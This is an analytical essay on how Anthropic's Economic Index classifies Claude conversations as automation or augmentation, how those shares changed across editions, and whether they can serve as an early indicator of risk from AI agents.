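# Automation and Augmentation Shares in AI Usage Data as an Indicator of Agentic Risk

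## How companies classify AI use as automation or augmentation

Companies that run AI chatbots study how people use them by sorting samples of conversations into automation and augmentation. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task, for example by typing "translate this into French" and taking the result, and as augmentation if the user works jointly with the chatbot, as in "let's write this report together". These examples come from Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), a news report on the Anthropic Economic Index, the best-known series of such figures. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, has published the Index since February 2025. On the Index's home page, Anthropic describes the distinction as whether people prefer to collaborate with Claude or delegate to it.

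The main figure in the series is the automation share, the percentage of sampled conversations in which a language model classified the user as delegating the task. Anthropic designed it to show how AI is changing work. A rising share might also be a warning about AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions with tools over many steps, because people who delegate more may check less. Whether the share can indicate that risk depends on what it counts, and therefore on how Anthropic turns chat logs into a percentage.

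### A distinction from labour economics

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), the first paper of the Index, took the terms "automation" and "augmentation" from economists who study technology and employment. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued in 2003 for describing a labour market by its tasks. A machine that does a task in place of a person, such as debugging code or cutting hair, substitutes for labour. But most jobs combine many tasks, and a machine that takes over some of them can raise the value of the person who does the rest. Autor argued in 2015 that this complementarity often increases demand for workers. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo added in 2018 that automation can also create new tasks.

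Business Today's *What AI economy looks like?*, an article on Anthropic's economic modelling, describes a nurse who uses AI to monitor patients, prepare documentation and plan schedules, but still does the work that needs a person. The nurse may also take on new duties, such as reviewing care plans drafted by an AI system. Neither "automated" nor "augmented" fits the whole job, which is why economists of this school analyse individual tasks.

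These economists use automation and augmentation to mean effects on workers, which researchers need data on employment, wages or hours to establish. Handa and colleagues had chat logs, so they used the words to describe how a user and a model divide the work within one conversation. This made the measurement possible but changed what the words mean. When a user tells Claude to write a sales email, the log is the same whether the user is displacing a paid copywriter, saving ten minutes of their own time, or getting a job done that nobody would have paid for.

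### From chat logs to work tasks

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic built in which Claude models read users' conversations and analysts receive only aggregated results. Anthropic uses it instead of having staff read the logs because users share private and commercial information, some of the content is distressing, and there are millions of messages a day.

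Clio first extracts facets, which are attributes of a single conversation. Ordinary code computes some facets, such as the number of turns, and a language model determines others, such as the topic, by answering a question about the conversation. In its general form, Clio then turns the topic summaries into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together, and groups neighbouring conversations with the k-means algorithm. A model writes a title and a summary for each group, and Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse. Clio protects privacy in four layers. The model leaves private details out of its conversation summaries, Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, the model leaves private details out of the group titles, and a last check removes any group whose description still contains private details. Tamkin and colleagues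 estimated the cost of a run over 100,000 conversations at $48.81, of which $45 went on facets. At that rate, a million conversations cost about $500, so a company can afford to repeat the analysis every few months.

The Index uses Clio with one large change. Handa and colleagues replaced the groups that Clio finds automatically with a fixed list of work tasks, and applied Clio's privacy rules to each task as if it were a group.

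For the automation analysis, Handa and colleagues sampled one million conversations from the free and Pro versions of the Claude.ai website between 16 and 23 December 2024. The sample left out business customers and software that calls Claude directly. Each conversation counts equally, so someone who opens forty short chats in a week counts forty times as much as someone who keeps one long chat going. To test whether this mattered, they counted accounts instead of conversations and found almost the same mix of occupations. The test covered only occupations, so it doesn't show whether heavy users delegate more than light ones.

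Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model of the time, then screened each conversation for relevance to work by answering the question "Does the conversation possibly involve an occupational task?" The word "possibly" made the screen broad. When Handa and colleagues checked the conversations that passed, 23% were not work, and between 5% and 10% were coursework. They kept these conversations because most still resembled somebody's job. A person planning their own diet, for example, is doing what a dietitian does. "Work" in this data therefore means a kind of task, whoever does it and whether or not they are paid. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that the method overstates some kinds of use, since instructions for a basic omelette take no culinary expertise.

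Claude then matched each remaining conversation to a task in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations by the tasks people in them perform. The version that Handa and colleagues used held 19,530 task statements, too many for Claude to process at once, so they built a hierarchy. Claude proposed broader headings for groups of about forty similar tasks, merged duplicates, assigned every task to a heading and then grouped the headings. The hierarchy had 12 headings at the top, 474 in the middle and the O*NET statements at the bottom. For each conversation, Claude chose the best of the 12 top headings, then the best heading beneath it, then the best task beneath that. Allowing up to three tasks per conversation gave similar results. Where several occupations share a task, Handa and colleagues divided its conversations equally among them. By this count, computer and mathematical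 occupations accounted for 37.2% of use.

Matching conversations to O*NET tasks has limits because O*NET is a static, American catalogue, and its general wording makes many tasks hard to tell apart. It also has no entries for work that AI creates. If a user supervises a group of AI agents, for example, Claude has to assign the conversation to the closest existing task, or the screening step excludes it.

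### The five labels

The O*NET match records what a conversation was about, but the automation share comes only from a separate prompt about how the user worked with Claude. In that prompt, Handa and colleagues asked Claude to identify "the primary collaboration pattern" from five options, concentrating on how the person frames requests and engages with the assistant. Handa and colleagues sorted the five patterns into automation and augmentation themselves, and neither word appears in the prompt.

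| Label | Group | Meaning in the prompt | Example from the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | The user delegates the complete task with minimal interaction | "Format this technical documentation in Markdown" |
| Feedback loop | Automation | User and model go back and forth, and the user mainly supplies feedback from the environment | A user asks for help with an error in a Python script, then comes back with the next error |
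| Task iteration | Augmentation | User and model go back and forth, and the user refines what the model produces | A user asks for a marketing strategy, then for concrete metrics in it |
| Learning | Augmentation | The user wants understanding rather than a finished task | "Can you explain how neural networks work?" |
| Validation | Augmentation | The user has the model check the user's own work | A user who has written a database query asks whether its logic is correct |

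Feedback loops and task iteration can look alike because both run over several turns. In a feedback loop, the user brings back an error message from a programming tool, whereas in task iteration the user responds with their own opinion of the draft. Nearly all the feedback loops in the first sample were coding and debugging. Directive conversations were mostly writing, such as business emails, with some schoolwork, including geometry problems for Claude to solve. Task iteration appeared in web design and in work on CVs and cover letters, and learning conversations appeared in general education. Validation was the smallest category and was almost entirely people checking translations.

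If D, F, T, L and V stand for the number of conversations under each label in the order of the table, the automation share is

(D + F) / (D + F + T + L + V).

In the first paper, automation made up 43% of the sample and augmentation 57%. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) put the directive share of that sample at 27%. Feedback loops, in which users come back to the chat with results, therefore made up about 16% of the sample, or more than a third of the automation share. Human raters agreed that Claude had picked the best label in 90.7% of 150 conversations.

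Two instructions in the prompt affect the result more than their length suggests. Under one of them, Claude had to classify a mixed conversation by the pattern that appears most often, regardless of importance. If a user spends ten turns asking how a company database works and in the eleventh tells Claude to write a script that deletes the old records, the conversation would most likely count as learning, and so as augmentation, even though its one consequential request was a delegation.

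The other instruction let Claude answer "None" when a conversation gave too little to go on, and Handa and colleagues told it to use that answer "liberally". They do not report how often it did so. Their automation and augmentation shares, 43% and 57%, add up to 100%, so the total must exclude the unlabelled conversations. For software that reaches Claude through Anthropic's own programming interface, the first-party API, Appel and colleagues reported 77% automation and 12% augmentation. The remaining 11% are presumably the "None" answers. Dror Poleg, in *Old/New*, a set of charts that draws on the public data, divides automation by the sum of automation and augmentation. Applied to the API figures, his formula gives about 87%. The 77% and 87% describe the same usage with different denominators, so anyone comparing shares across releases has to check which denominator each one uses.

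Once each conversation has a task and a pattern, Clio counts the conversations in each combination and removes combinations with too few. Handa and colleagues excluded any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts, to protect privacy and reduce statistical noise. Appel and colleagues applied the same minimums to every cell in their tables, including combinations such as one task in one country. They required at least 500 conversations and 250 accounts for groups of requests that Clio identifies by itself.

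These minimums have little effect on a share computed over a whole platform, but they can distort the figures for a single task. When comparing tasks, Appel and colleagues entered a collaboration pattern as 0% wherever the privacy rule had hidden it. A task might have 40 directive conversations and 14 each of task iteration, learning and validation. More than half of its 82 conversations are collaborative, but each collaborative pattern falls below the minimum of 15, so the task would appear wholly automated. The percentage of tasks reported as "automation-dominant" depends partly on these zeros.

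The minimums also make the published data poorly suited to finding rare events. Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio is not useful for finding rare but possibly very consequential patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse. When Anthropic's safety staff use Clio to find people who break the company's rules, they switch off the minimums and can trace results back to accounts, under restricted access. The Economic Index is produced with the minimums on, so it leaves out the rare cases.

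### What happens outside the chat

The labels are based only on the text of the conversation. Handa and colleagues could not observe whether people copied code into their programs, put suggested sentences into documents, checked answers against other sources or took an output only as inspiration. For example, two users might each ask Claude for a contract clause in a single message. Even if one has a lawyer go through the clause line by line and the other pastes it into a contract and signs, both conversations are directive and add the same amount to the automation share.

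Handa and colleagues conclude from this gap that the true share of augmentation may be higher than 57%, because people may edit what they receive after leaving the chat. They add that handing over a simple task can still enhance a person's abilities when it is part of a larger workflow that the person directs. Both points are fair, but the gap could also make the measured share too high. A user who asks how a firewall rule works, and whose chat is labeled as learning, may paste the answer into a live server without testing it. The errors might roughly cancel for an economist, but not for someone worried about unchecked actions, because the data don't show whether the user checked the answer after leaving the chat.

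The classifier cannot determine what a user did with an answer, because that information is not in its input. Tamkin and colleagues list this among Clio's fundamental limitations. Better models could reduce other errors, such as a summary that misses the user's sarcasm, but not this one. The API data contain even less information. Each record is one prompt and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange, so it does not show whether anyone checked the output. Appel and colleagues write that the output usually goes straight to end users or into other systems.

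Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) acknowledges that the company previously lacked visibility into Claude's impact outside user sessions. It presents first findings from a survey, launched in April 2026, that asks people how they think AI is changing their work, and introduces a classifier that labels the output of each conversation. The survey can collect people's beliefs about their own habits, and the classifier can describe what Claude produced, but neither tracks where a particular output is used after the conversation.

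## The published figures and the risk argument built on them

Anthropic published six editions of the Economic Index between February 2025 and June 2026. On Claude.ai, the automation share rose from a little over 40% in December 2024 to 49% in August 2025, then fell to about 44% by February 2026. The directive share, which leaves out feedback loops, rose 12 points and then fell 7.

Agentic risk is the harm that AI agents could do through error, misuse or pursuit of unintended goals. Readers who take these figures as a warning of that risk first have to establish how far the share has risen, and the answer depends on which editions they compare.

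### The six editions

| Edition | Sample dates | Product | Directive share | Automation share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 16–23 December 2024 | Claude.ai | 27% | 43%, later restated as 41% |
| March 2025 | 11 days in February and March 2025 | Claude.ai | – | About 43% |
| September 2025 | 4–11 August 2025 | Claude.ai | 39% | 49% |
| September 2025 | 4–11 August 2025 | First-party API | – | 77% |
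| January 2026 | 13–20 November 2025 | Claude.ai | 32% | 45% |
| January 2026 | 13–20 November 2025 | First-party API | 64% | About 75% |
| March 2026 | 5–12 February 2026 | Claude.ai | About 32% (estimate) | 44% (second-hand figure) |
| March 2026 | 5–12 February 2026 | First-party API | – | Lower than in November |
| June 2026 | Daily, including April and May 2026 | Chat and Cowork together, API separately | – | – |

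A dash marks a share with no confirmed figure. The August dates come from the file names in Anthropic's public dataset.

The first sample has two published automation shares. Handa and colleagues reported 43% automation and 57% augmentation, but *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), the January 2026 edition, reported 41% and 56% for the same sample. The newer figures leave about 3% of conversations unlabelled, whereas the original ones add up to 100%. The different denominator probably explains most of the gap, since 41 out of 97 is a little over 42%. The restated 41% is the better starting point for comparisons because the August and November figures also count unlabelled conversations in the total (3.9% and 3.0%, respectively).

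For the March 2025 edition, *Insights from Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, Anthropic (2025) repeated the analysis on a million chats from the 11 days after the model's release. Augmentation stayed at 57%, which implies an automation share of about 43%. Learning conversations rose from about 23% to 28% of the total, so the combined share of task iteration and validation must have fallen by about as much. Delegation did not rise immediately with a more capable model, which is weak evidence against the idea that it simply follows capability, since 11 days may be too short for habits to change. Anthropic also stopped screening out conversations unrelated to work and used a newer model as the classifier, so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable.

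The automation share first rose clearly in August 2025. The directive share was 39%, 12 points higher than in December 2024, but the automation share was only 6 points higher on the original figures. Feedback loops, the other part of automation, must therefore have fallen from about 16% of conversations to 10%. With the restated December 2024 figure, automation rose by 8 points and feedback loops fell from 14% to 10%.

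Other data from the same edition may explain this. Appel and colleagues found that tasks involving new code grew from 4.1% to 8.6% of conversations, while debugging fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. Since feedback loops had been mostly coding and debugging, the declines in debugging and in feedback loops may reflect the same change. They suggest that the models had become more reliable, which would let users spend less time fixing errors.

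A user who comes back with an error message has at least run the code. Suppose a programmer used to paste in three error messages before a script worked, and now takes the first version and leaves. Both conversations count as automation, so the automation share stays the same, but the second contains no sign that anyone tested the script. The directive share rises, which makes it the more informative of the two figures as a sign of risk, although it would also rise if the code had worked the first time.

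The rest of the increase in the directive share came from a decline in collaborative use. Augmentation fell from 56% to 47%, mostly because task iteration and learning became less common, and automation exceeded augmentation on Claude.ai for the first time.

By November 2025, much of this had reversed. The directive share was down to 32%, automation was at 45% and augmentation was back above half, at 52%. Anthropic reported that the shift back was broad-based and suggested that product changes had encouraged collaboration. Between the two samples, Claude.ai had gained file creation, memory that persists across chats, and Skills, a feature for customising workflows. Anthropic had also switched to a newer classifier. It concluded that the August spike had overstated how fast automation was growing, but that the underlying trend was still upward because the share remained above its starting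 point.

Sampling error can't explain swings this large. With a million conversations and a share near 45%, the 95% margin of error is about a tenth of a percentage point. The margin is somewhat wider in practice because one person can contribute many conversations, but not wide enough to explain a 4-point fall. A greater source of uncertainty is that Anthropic drew most of these samples from one week each. A school holiday, a product launch or an advertising campaign can make a week unusual, and a larger sample from the same week wouldn't correct for that.

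*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the March 2026 edition, reported that augmentation on Claude.ai had risen slightly by February 2026, through small increases in validation and learning. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reports an augmentation share of 53%. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a third-party summary, gives the same figure, and 44% for automation. It also reports that feedback loops made up about 12% of conversations for both new and long-standing users. Subtracting 12 from 44 gives a directive share of about 32%, the same as in November.

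The automation share on Claude.ai rose by about 3 percentage points between December 2024 and February 2026, and the directive share rose by about 5. By August 2025, eight months into that period, they had risen by 8 and 12 points. Anyone who bases an argument on a rising share therefore has to specify the period.

In the API data, by contrast, Anthropic reported that the automation share "decreased sharply" between November and February, while augmentation rose only slightly. Automated, augmented and unlabelled records must add up to 100%, so if both descriptions are accurate, the unlabelled share must have grown. One possible cause is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had come to account for a large share of sampled API traffic. Claude Code splits a job into many small requests, and a single request may give the classifier too little to label. Anthropic hasn't confirmed this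 explanation, but if it is right, growing use of an agent lowered the automation share.

The shares of two kinds of API workflow that need little human involvement at least doubled over the same three months. One was sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting cold emails. The other was automated trading and market operations, in which Claude monitors markets or positions and proposes specific investments.

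With the June 2026 edition, Anthropic replaced week-long samples with continuous daily ones. It also combined ordinary chats with sessions in Cowork, a product that brings Claude Code's ability to work on files to people who aren't programmers. Anthropic said that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because sessions increasingly consist of long-running agentic tasks. The main text gives no overall automation or directive share. Instead, Anthropic calculated an automation share for each survey respondent from up to 20 of their sessions. The Index was last updated on 26 June 2026, according to its home page.

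### From an economic measure to a warning sign

In the March 2026 edition of the Index, Anthropic wrote that it wants to understand the economic effects of AI as early as possible, so that researchers and policymakers have time to prepare. In January 2026 it had added a rating of how much decision-making users leave to Claude, explaining that tracking this would help forecast the pace of automation. Both aims concern changes in jobs or productivity.

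When Anthropic launched the Index, Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) pointed out that only AI providers see directly what people do with their tools. If that lets Anthropic see early which tasks people hand over to AI, it might also let Anthropic see early where people have stopped supervising the work, which matters for safety.

PPC Land's article on the March 2026 edition similarly described the growth of automated trading as a sign of an emerging risk for programmatic advertising, in which software buys advertising space automatically. In PPC Land's view, financial decisions made without a person in the loop raise the same questions about accountability, the spread of errors and exposure to manipulation. This claim is narrower than one based on the automation share because it concerns a particular activity in which a mistake can lose money. The automation share counts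 that activity together with requests to format a document.

Anthropic's safety staff use Clio to look for individual offenders, but the argument about the automation share concerns a trend across users, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

To get from a rising automation share to a warning about agents, the argument needs six premises:

1. The label tracks delegation. When Claude labels more conversations as directive or feedback loop, people must really be handing over more of their work. If a new classifier draws the line in a different place, the share can rise although nobody has changed how they work.
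2. The sample represents use. The conversations in the sample must resemble the use that could cause harm. If the riskiest work takes place in coding agents and the series covers chats, the share can stay flat as the danger grows.
3. The change is in behaviour, not in the mix. The share can rise through a composition effect, in which the mix of users or tasks changes while behaviour inside each group stays the same.
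4. Delegated work includes unattended consequential action. This means an act by an AI system that changes something outside the conversation, matters if it is wrong, and takes effect before a person has checked it. Paying an invoice without approval would qualify, but translating a menu for a curious reader would not.
5. People delegate beyond what is warranted. If AI systems become more reliable as fast as people come to rely on them, more delegation need not mean a larger share of uncaught mistakes.
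6. The share moves before harm does. A leading indicator is a measure that regularly changes before the outcome of interest does, early enough to act on. If the share rises only after accidents have become common, accident reports would serve just as well.

A composition effect can move the overall automation share by several points. In March 2025, Anthropic found that community and social service tasks were nearly 75% augmentation, while computing tasks were closer to an even split. Suppose conversations were divided equally between these two kinds of task, with automation shares of 25% and 50%. The overall automation share would be 37.5%. If computing then grew to 70% of conversations, the overall share would rise to 42.5%, with no change in how people used Claude for either kind of task. That 5-point rise is larger than the net change on Claude.ai between December 2024 and February 2026.

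A simple formula shows what each premise contributes. Let V be the number of tasks people bring to AI in a month and D the fraction they delegate. Let C be the fraction of delegated tasks that include an unattended consequential action, and E the fraction of those in which the system makes a mistake that a reasonable check would have caught. The expected number of uncaught mistakes is then

V × D × C × E.

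The published automation share is at best an estimate of D. A change in the share can be read as a change in D only if the premises about labels, sampling and mix hold. The premise about consequential action holds only if C is large enough to matter, and the premise about unwarranted delegation holds only if E does not fall as D rises. The formula describes a single month, so it does not include timing.

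In a hypothetical case with a million tasks a month, a C of 2% and an E of 5%, a rise in D from 41% to 49% would increase uncaught mistakes from 410 to 490 a month. If C also doubled because people had connected their AI systems to email and payment accounts, the total would be 980. An analyst who tracked only the automation share would miss this doubling, which is a larger effect than the roughly 20% increase from delegation.

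By the same formula, delegation can grow even as the automation share falls. Between August and November 2025, the automation share on Claude.ai fell from 49% to 45%. If total use grew by more than 9%, people still delegated more conversations in November than in August.

The full conclusion requires all six premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six were true would be about 26%. The premises are not truly independent, and 80% is only an example, but a conclusion that depends on several plausible premises can still be unlikely. Weaker conclusions need fewer premises. For instance, if only the premises about labels, sampling and mix hold, the automation share is still a good measure of delegation, which an economist might find useful even if it did not predict accidents.

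### The case for the argument

Supporters of usage data as a risk indicator can point to its speed. Incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong, and surveys depend on what people remember and choose to admit. Conversation logs record behaviour as it happens, and a company can classify them cheaply. Daily samples make the measure faster still. Anthropic found that tax conversations were eight times as common on 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. They stayed about as high on 15 April and dropped sharply the next day. Usage data can evidently show a change in what people ask about within a day. It is less clear whether it can show a change in how carefully people check the answers, because carelessness is harder to identify in a conversation than a topic is.

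Appel and colleagues found that the August 2025 rise in directive use appeared across a wide range of occupations, so a shift towards easily automated tasks doesn't seem to account for it. Directive use still rose significantly when they reran the August sample with the previous classifier. They suggested that better models may need fewer follow-up corrections, or that users may have gained the confidence to hand over complete tasks. Either way, people took part in fewer intermediate steps, which is the behaviour the risk argument is about. But the November reversal was also broad-based, which weakens this evidence. If new features can lower the share within three months, features may also have helped to raise it, and a measure this sensitive to product design is a less direct guide to people's trust.

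Supporters of the risk argument can also point to evidence that people delegate most in products that can act. Anthropic rated sessions from 1 to 5 for how much Claude could decide on its own, and Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork sessions. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more within the same kinds of task, and the rest from differences in what they were producing. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session took one human prompt.

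The choice of model doesn't explain the whole gap either. When Anthropic compared only sessions that used Sonnet, its mid-range model, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. A person's willingness to delegate therefore seems to depend partly on the tool. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. These findings don't prove that the work went unchecked, since a person can give one instruction and then read the whole result.

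These findings suggest how chat data might give advance notice of unattended use. People could try a task in a chat, find that Claude does it well, and then build it into software that runs without them. Anthropic similarly wrote in January 2026 that tasks which prove automatable might "graduate" from chat to the API. Coding appears to be doing so. Anthropic found that between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% on the API. If tasks usually take this route, delegation in chats would precede unattended use.

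Once a company turns a task into an API workflow, its employees may stop bringing that task to Claude.ai. Claude.ai then loses some of its most delegated conversations, so its automation share can fall just as people stop supervising the work. A fall in that share could therefore mean either that people have become more careful or that they have moved to agents.

The Index's best support for the claim that people delegate too much is its comparison of delegation with success. In November 2025, Claude judged that it had succeeded in 67% of conversations on Claude.ai and 49% on the API, where the directive share was twice as high. One would expect this gap if people handed over work that Claude couldn't do well, but the comparison is rough because Claude graded its own performance and had only single exchanges to judge from on the API. Anthropic suggests that back-and-forth helps because it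 lets users clarify and correct course.

Newer users show a similar pattern. In February 2026, according to Business Data Solutions, 38.1% of conversations were directive among people who had joined Claude in the previous six months, against 29.4% among longer-standing users. The longer-standing users also succeeded more often, by about 5 percentage points overall and about 3 when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task. The gap in directive use could mean that newcomers trust Claude too much, but they also make more requests that need little supervision, such as checking a sports score or writing a haiku. Anthropic acknowledged that the result counts against its earlier hypothesis that growing confidence explained the August rise. If confidence grew with experience, longer-standing users should have been the more directive group.

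In the June 2026 edition's survey of roughly 9,700 people, those with a higher automation share said that AI could do more of their work entirely on its own. Anthropic suggests that people may learn what AI can do by handing over whole tasks, or that people who already believe in it may be more willing to delegate. For the risk argument, the important question is whether respondents are right about what AI can do, and a survey of their opinions can't answer it.

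The argument is more plausible if the automation share is used only to prompt further study, not to predict how many accidents will happen. When the share rose, Anthropic or an outside researcher would look more closely at which tasks people are delegating and what the systems can change. A false alarm would waste only some research time, so the measure could be useful even if several of the premises were uncertain. But it could also miss changes that deserve study. In February 2026, the API's automation share was falling while automated trading workflows were at least doubling their share of the traffic, so a researcher waiting for a rise would not have been prompted to investigate.

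## Where the line between automation and augmentation falls

The argument that a rising automation share warns of danger from agents assumes that the automation label tracks delegation. It does in easy cases, such as a request to translate a document, but less reliably near the boundary with augmentation. Feedback loops are so close to that boundary that researchers using the same Anthropic data have disagreed about whether to count them as automation or augmentation.

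### Four hard cases

A user might ask Claude for a program that merges two customer lists, then spend an hour running it and pasting error messages back into the chat. Under Handa and colleagues' prompt, this is a feedback loop, and therefore automation, because the user is "mainly providing feedback from the environment". But they also describe automation as AI carrying out tasks "with minimal human involvement", which doesn't seem to fit a user who has been involved for an hour.

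The best defence of the automation label is that the user contributes effort but no judgement, passing messages between the program and Claude while Claude works out what went wrong each time. But nothing Claude writes takes effect until the user runs it, so they could stop at any point. With a coding agent that runs the program and reads the errors itself, the same user might type one request and wait, which would make the session directive. Both sessions count as automation, although only the first gives the user a chance to step in between attempts.

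In the second case, a user sends a one-line request for a cover letter, copies the result into a document and rewrites nearly every sentence by hand. The chat contains one request and one answer, so it is directive, which counts as automation. If the user had asked Claude to make the same changes, the chat would be task iteration, which counts as augmentation, even though the user would have done less of the writing. A chatbot that made revision inside the chat easier could therefore lower the automation share while people wrote less themselves.

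In the third case, a user spends a dozen messages comparing office suppliers with Claude and then writes "just do it all". Since Claude labels a mixed conversation by its most frequent pattern, it would probably label this one task iteration or learning. That is reasonable for describing how the two spent their time, but less so if Claude can place the orders itself. A rule based on the final instruction, or on the most complete delegation anywhere in the conversation, would label it directive. Either rule would suit a study of agents better, though both would also label a long collaboration directive if it ended with a request for a summary.

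In the fourth case, the user asks a question and acts on the answer without reading it properly. Handa and colleagues found that learning conversations were especially common in tasks such as offering "gastroenterology and digestive health advice". Someone might ask whether to stop taking a medicine before a procedure, see "yes" at the start of the reply, and stop taking it without reading the rest. Because the person asked for information, the conversation counts as learning, which is a type of augmentation. If the same person had asked Claude to write a medication plan for the week, the conversation would probably be directive, which is a type of automation. The label depends on how the person words the request, even though they rely on Claude equally in both cases.

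Validation has a similar problem. A user might ask Claude to check a database query and "suggest any improvements". If the user had written "fix this query" instead, Claude would have done much the same work, but the request would look like delegation.

### The feedback loop

The definitions of a feedback loop and task iteration begin almost identically, with a person and a model that "engage in iterative dialogue". The only difference is that the person relays outside results in a feedback loop and responds with their own view of the draft in task iteration.

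In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic illustrated the feedback loop with "edit this email…make it more casual". The feedback came from the user, who read the email and wanted a different tone, rather than from a program. Similarly, the user in the original example of task iteration read a marketing strategy and asked for "some concrete metrics".

The word "feedback" can cause this confusion because it applies to both categories. In its January 2026 edition, Anthropic summarised augmentation as conversations in which the user "learns, iterates on a task, or gets feedback from Claude". So feedback from Claude to the user indicates augmentation, as does the user's own criticism of a draft, but an error message that the user passes to Claude indicates automation.

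Anthropic may have changed the prompt so that light editing requests, like the one in the email example, now count as feedback loops, or it may have kept the prompt and chosen a poor illustration. The June edition describes automated conversations as those in which Claude completes a task "with little to no input from the user". If that is now the test, the classification depends on how much input the user provides, wherever that input comes from. A request for a more casual tone would easily count as automated, while an hour of pasting error messages arguably would not.

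The available evidence weakly suggests that the example is a poor illustration of a feedback loop rather than evidence of a changed definition. In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had sorted conversations into five interaction types since its first report. The main text of the June edition lists three changes to the data pipeline: more frequent sampling, a classifier for outputs and more detailed data releases. It does not mention a new definition of feedback loops, but this omission proves little because Anthropic describes further changes in method in a separate appendix. AI Blew My Mind, a newsletter that explained the Index to general readers after the June edition, still describes a feedback loop as repeated input "from the outside environment".

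The June survey results also fit the older meaning. Anthropic found that women's automation share was 7.3 percentage points lower than men's after accounting for occupation, and that women tended to use Claude more iteratively. It treats both findings as signs of more collaborative use, which makes sense only if iterating on a draft usually counts as augmentation.

The distinction can move the headline figure a long way. In the December 2024 sample, task iteration and validation together made up about 34% of conversations, the remainder after directive use, feedback loops and learning. Validation was the smallest of the five categories, below the 16% for feedback loops, so task iteration must have been between 18% and 34%. Depending on where the line falls, the same conversations give these automation shares:

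| Labels counted as automation | Automation share, December 2024 |
|---|---|
| Directive only | 27% |
| Directive and feedback loop (Anthropic's grouping) | 43% |
| Directive, feedback loop and task iteration | 61–77% |

Nobody has proposed the last grouping, but even a partial move towards it would mislead. If a looser definition reclassified a quarter of task iteration conversations as feedback loops, the automation share would rise by between 4 and 9 points, compared with a net rise of about 3 points on Claude.ai between December 2024 and February 2026. Comparing the share across editions therefore requires the exact prompt for each one and, ideally, a sample that Anthropic has labelled with both the old prompt and the new one.

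### The 78.7% recount

Jadhav and Danve (2026) move the line in the other direction in their preprint, *The AI Skills Shift*. They test four language models on written tasks for each of the 35 skills in O*NET and compare the scores with Anthropic's usage data. Based on the interaction patterns of 3,364 tasks, they report that 78.7% of AI use is augmentation and 21.3% is automation. They repeat the figure in their conclusion as evidence that AI is changing how people work more than it is replacing them, and cite it when advising companies on training.

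Jadhav and Danve count only directive use as automation. They classify feedback loops (32.5%) as augmentation and describe them as cases in which "humans iteratively refine AI outputs", which is almost exactly how Handa and colleagues defined task iteration. Jadhav and Danve also write that Anthropic's research found augmentation to be about four times as common as automation, but the figures from Handa and colleagues give a ratio of about 1.3 to 1.

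Leaving feedback loops out of automation is defensible when studying supervision, since the user at least sees the result of each attempt. But this choice determines whether most use is classified as automated. If feedback loops counted as automation, Jadhav and Danve's figures would give 53.8% automation and 46.2% augmentation. Poleg's *AI at Work* keeps Anthropic's grouping when charting the same series, and therefore shows a much higher automation share.

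A second problem is that Jadhav and Danve do not state how they weighted the tasks. An average in which every task counts equally differs from one in which every conversation does. In the January 2026 edition of the Index, Anthropic reported that the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai accounted for 24% of conversations. They would have a combined weight of only 0.3% if all 3,364 tasks counted equally. Anthropic's *EconomicIndex* (2025), the public dataset behind the Index, keeps the collaboration patterns for each task in one file and the task percentages in others, so researchers have to combine them to weight tasks by use.

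Equal weighting doesn't explain the 32.5%. Feedback loops have made up about 10% to 16% of Claude.ai conversations in the editions where the share can be worked out, and they come overwhelmingly from coding. Coding accounts for a far larger share of Claude's use than of the O*NET catalogue, so counting every task equally should make feedback loops rarer. A simpler explanation is that Jadhav and Danve swapped the figures for feedback loops and task iteration, which would account for both the size of the number and their description of it. This is only an inference from the figures, and nothing in the paper indicates such a mistake, but anyone could check it against the public file.

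If they did swap the two, task iteration was 32.5% and learning 29.9%, which leaves 16.3% for feedback loops and validation together. Automation would then be between 21.3% and 37.6% under Anthropic's grouping. Augmentation would still be the majority, as Jadhav and Danve claim, but probably a smaller one than they report.

### OpenAI's and Microsoft's categories

Other companies avoid the feedback loop because they classify conversations differently. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, sorts messages to OpenAI's chatbot by what the user wanted. Asking, which means seeking information or advice, made up 49% of messages. Doing, which means requesting a piece of work such as a draft or some code, made up 40% of all messages and 56% of those related to work. The remaining 11% were Expressing, which means sharing a thought or feeling without wanting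 information, advice or a piece of work.

The 40% share for Doing and the 43% automation share that Handa and colleagues published measure different things, and their similarity is a coincidence. Chatterji and colleagues labelled individual messages, whereas Anthropic gives one label to a whole conversation. A chat with nine questions and one instruction contains nine Asking messages and one Doing message, but Anthropic would count it once, as learning. Doing also includes work that Anthropic calls augmentation, such as a request to make a draft more formal after an hour of joint editing. Expressing has no equivalent among Anthropic's five labels, and the two companies sampled different users at different times.

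*Working with AI*, a 2025 paper by Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft, separates the user's task from the chatbot's. It analyses 200,000 conversations from 2024 with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's search chatbot. For each one, it identifies the O*NET work activities that the user was trying to accomplish and those that the AI performed. If a user asks how to print a document, for example, the user's goal is to operate office equipment and the AI's action is to teach somebody how. In 40% of conversations, the two sets of activities did not overlap.

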